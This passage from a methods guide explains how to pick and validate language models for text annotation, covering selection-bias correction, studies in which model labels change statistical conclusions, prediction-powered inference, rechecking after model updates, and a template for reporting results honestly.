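$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{\text{answered}} S_j + \sum_{\text{unanswered}} \hat S_j + m\,(S_{\text{new}} - \hat S_{\text{new}})\Big].$$

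$S$ is a real score and $\hat S$ is a predicted one. If the predictions are too high on average, the last term lowers the estimate by the same average amount. To find the best model 95% of the time, the method needed up to 46% fewer model runs than a standard adaptive method.

The finalists' scores from the early rounds are still too high, because luck helped them get through. The company should therefore score them on fresh messages from the inbox where it will use the model, as in the December example.

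### When the labels feed a statistical analysis

Researchers who annotate text usually want to compare groups or periods, so the mistakes that matter to them are those that change the comparison. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by repeating 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies with 18 models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran the same regression for each hypothesis on human labels and on model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels produced a significant effect where the human labels had none, missed a significant effect found with the human labels, or reversed its direction.

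GPT-4o had the lowest risk of a wrong conclusion, 31%, with false alarms and missed or reversed effects weighted equally. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. GPT-4o did best on the sample in 49% of cases, so the gain must have averaged about 8 points in the others. Baumann and colleagues call such improvements minor in their recommendations.

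The average risk across all 18 models was 38%, and five models were within about two points of GPT-4o. Most of the benefit of selecting a model therefore seems to come from avoiding weak ones, so a company or researcher choosing among several strong models has less to gain.

High accuracy didn't guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, some configurations had an F1 score of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. A simulation by Yang and Wang shows how this can happen. Three simulated annotators read patient notes for side effects of a drug whose true effect in the regression was 1.0. One made random mistakes, was right 85% of the time and led to an estimate of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but one mostly missed side effects in treated patients, which led to an estimate of 0.37, and the other mostly missed them in untreated patients, which led to an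 estimate of 1.43.

Yang and Wang found the same problem in real studies. They had eight models score children's essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 from human scores. The model that agreed best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. In a study of Russian television news, two of the eight models reversed the original finding.

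The models that Baumann and colleagues tested are now dated, so the 31% may not apply to current ones. Nakamura and colleagues included models up to GPT-5.5 and challenge the assumption that the human label is the right one. On the clearer half of their tasks, people agreed with each other at 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. But their three coders were the authors, working without training or discussion, which makes human agreement an easy standard for the models to match. Nakamura and colleagues also measured agreement on texts, not how often a study's conclusion changes.

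Ambiguous texts can't easily explain all of the earlier result either, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, though many of their tasks had only one annotator. Their measure has a different weakness, which is that it treats the conclusion from human labels as true, although that conclusion also depends on a limited sample and could easily change when the p-value is near 0.05.

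A researcher can also use the labelled items to correct the final estimate. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes several such methods, including prediction-powered inference. To estimate the share of complaints in the whole inbox, the company could calculate

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of complaints among the 200 labelled texts, $\bar f$ is the share of texts that the model flags, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model gets. With human labels alone, the standard error is 2.83 points. With the best $\lambda$ (0.50 for A and 0.45 for B), it is 2.45 points with A and 2.44 with B. Either model is worth about 67 extra labels, and A's three-point lead in accuracy is worth nothing for this purpose.

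Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false alarms but missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects than mixing human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model had a lower overall risk, about 20%. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), expert labels for 5–10% of the texts are typically enough for a correction. A percentage is an odd rule because precision depends mainly on the number of labels, and 5% is 50 labels for a collection of 1,000 texts but 3,400 for one of 68,000.

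### Rechecking after a change

*OLAF* (2025), a proposed framework for annotation in software research, notes that providers' updates can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, counted four new versions of ChatGPT between July 2024 and mid-March 2025.

The company can check for this without new labels by saving A's answers to the 200 texts and running A on the same texts every month. If more than a few answers change with randomness switched off, it should score A and B again. This check can't detect a change in the customers. The company would need labels on recent messages for that.

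Switching models can make it look as if customers are complaining more or less often. On the 200 texts, A flags 20% as complaints and B flags 29%. If the company moved from A to B in June, its monthly chart would show complaints rising by almost half even if what customers wrote hadn't changed. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that researchers who switch models partway through a project may reverse their conclusion as a result. The company should run both models on the same month's messages before joining the two sets of monthly figures.

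### A report template

The entries below assume that staff chose the prompts using other messages and that models C to F scored too low to join the top tier.

| What to report | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Items | 200 emails drawn at random from those received in March, labelled by staff |
| Strata and weights | 40 complaints and 160 other texts, the same shares as in the inbox, so every text counts equally |
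| Configurations | Six models with five prompts each, 30 in all; one prompt per model scored on these texts; exact versions, prompts and settings attached |
| Scores | A 84% (95% interval 78% to 88%), or about 83% after correcting for selection between A and B; B 81% |
| Paired difference | A ahead by 3 points (−2 to 8); A alone right on 16 texts, B alone on 10 |
| Difference by stratum | Complaints: B ahead by 15 points (2 to 28, rough because only eight texts differ). Other texts: A ahead by 7.5 (2.4 to 12.6) |
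| Top tier | A and B, order unresolved |
| Where the claim applies | Emails like those of March with about 20% complaints; B would lead if complaints exceeded roughly a third; not tested on chat, other languages or later products |
| Decision | Use A; compare A and B again on December messages |

An overclaiming summary would be: "Model A is the best model for detecting customer complaints, with 84% accuracy."

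A corrected version would read, "On 200 emails from March, model A classified 84% correctly and model B 81%. This difference is too small for this test to show which model is more accurate. We are using A for now, although B found more of the complaints (B found 30 of 40, and A found 24)."
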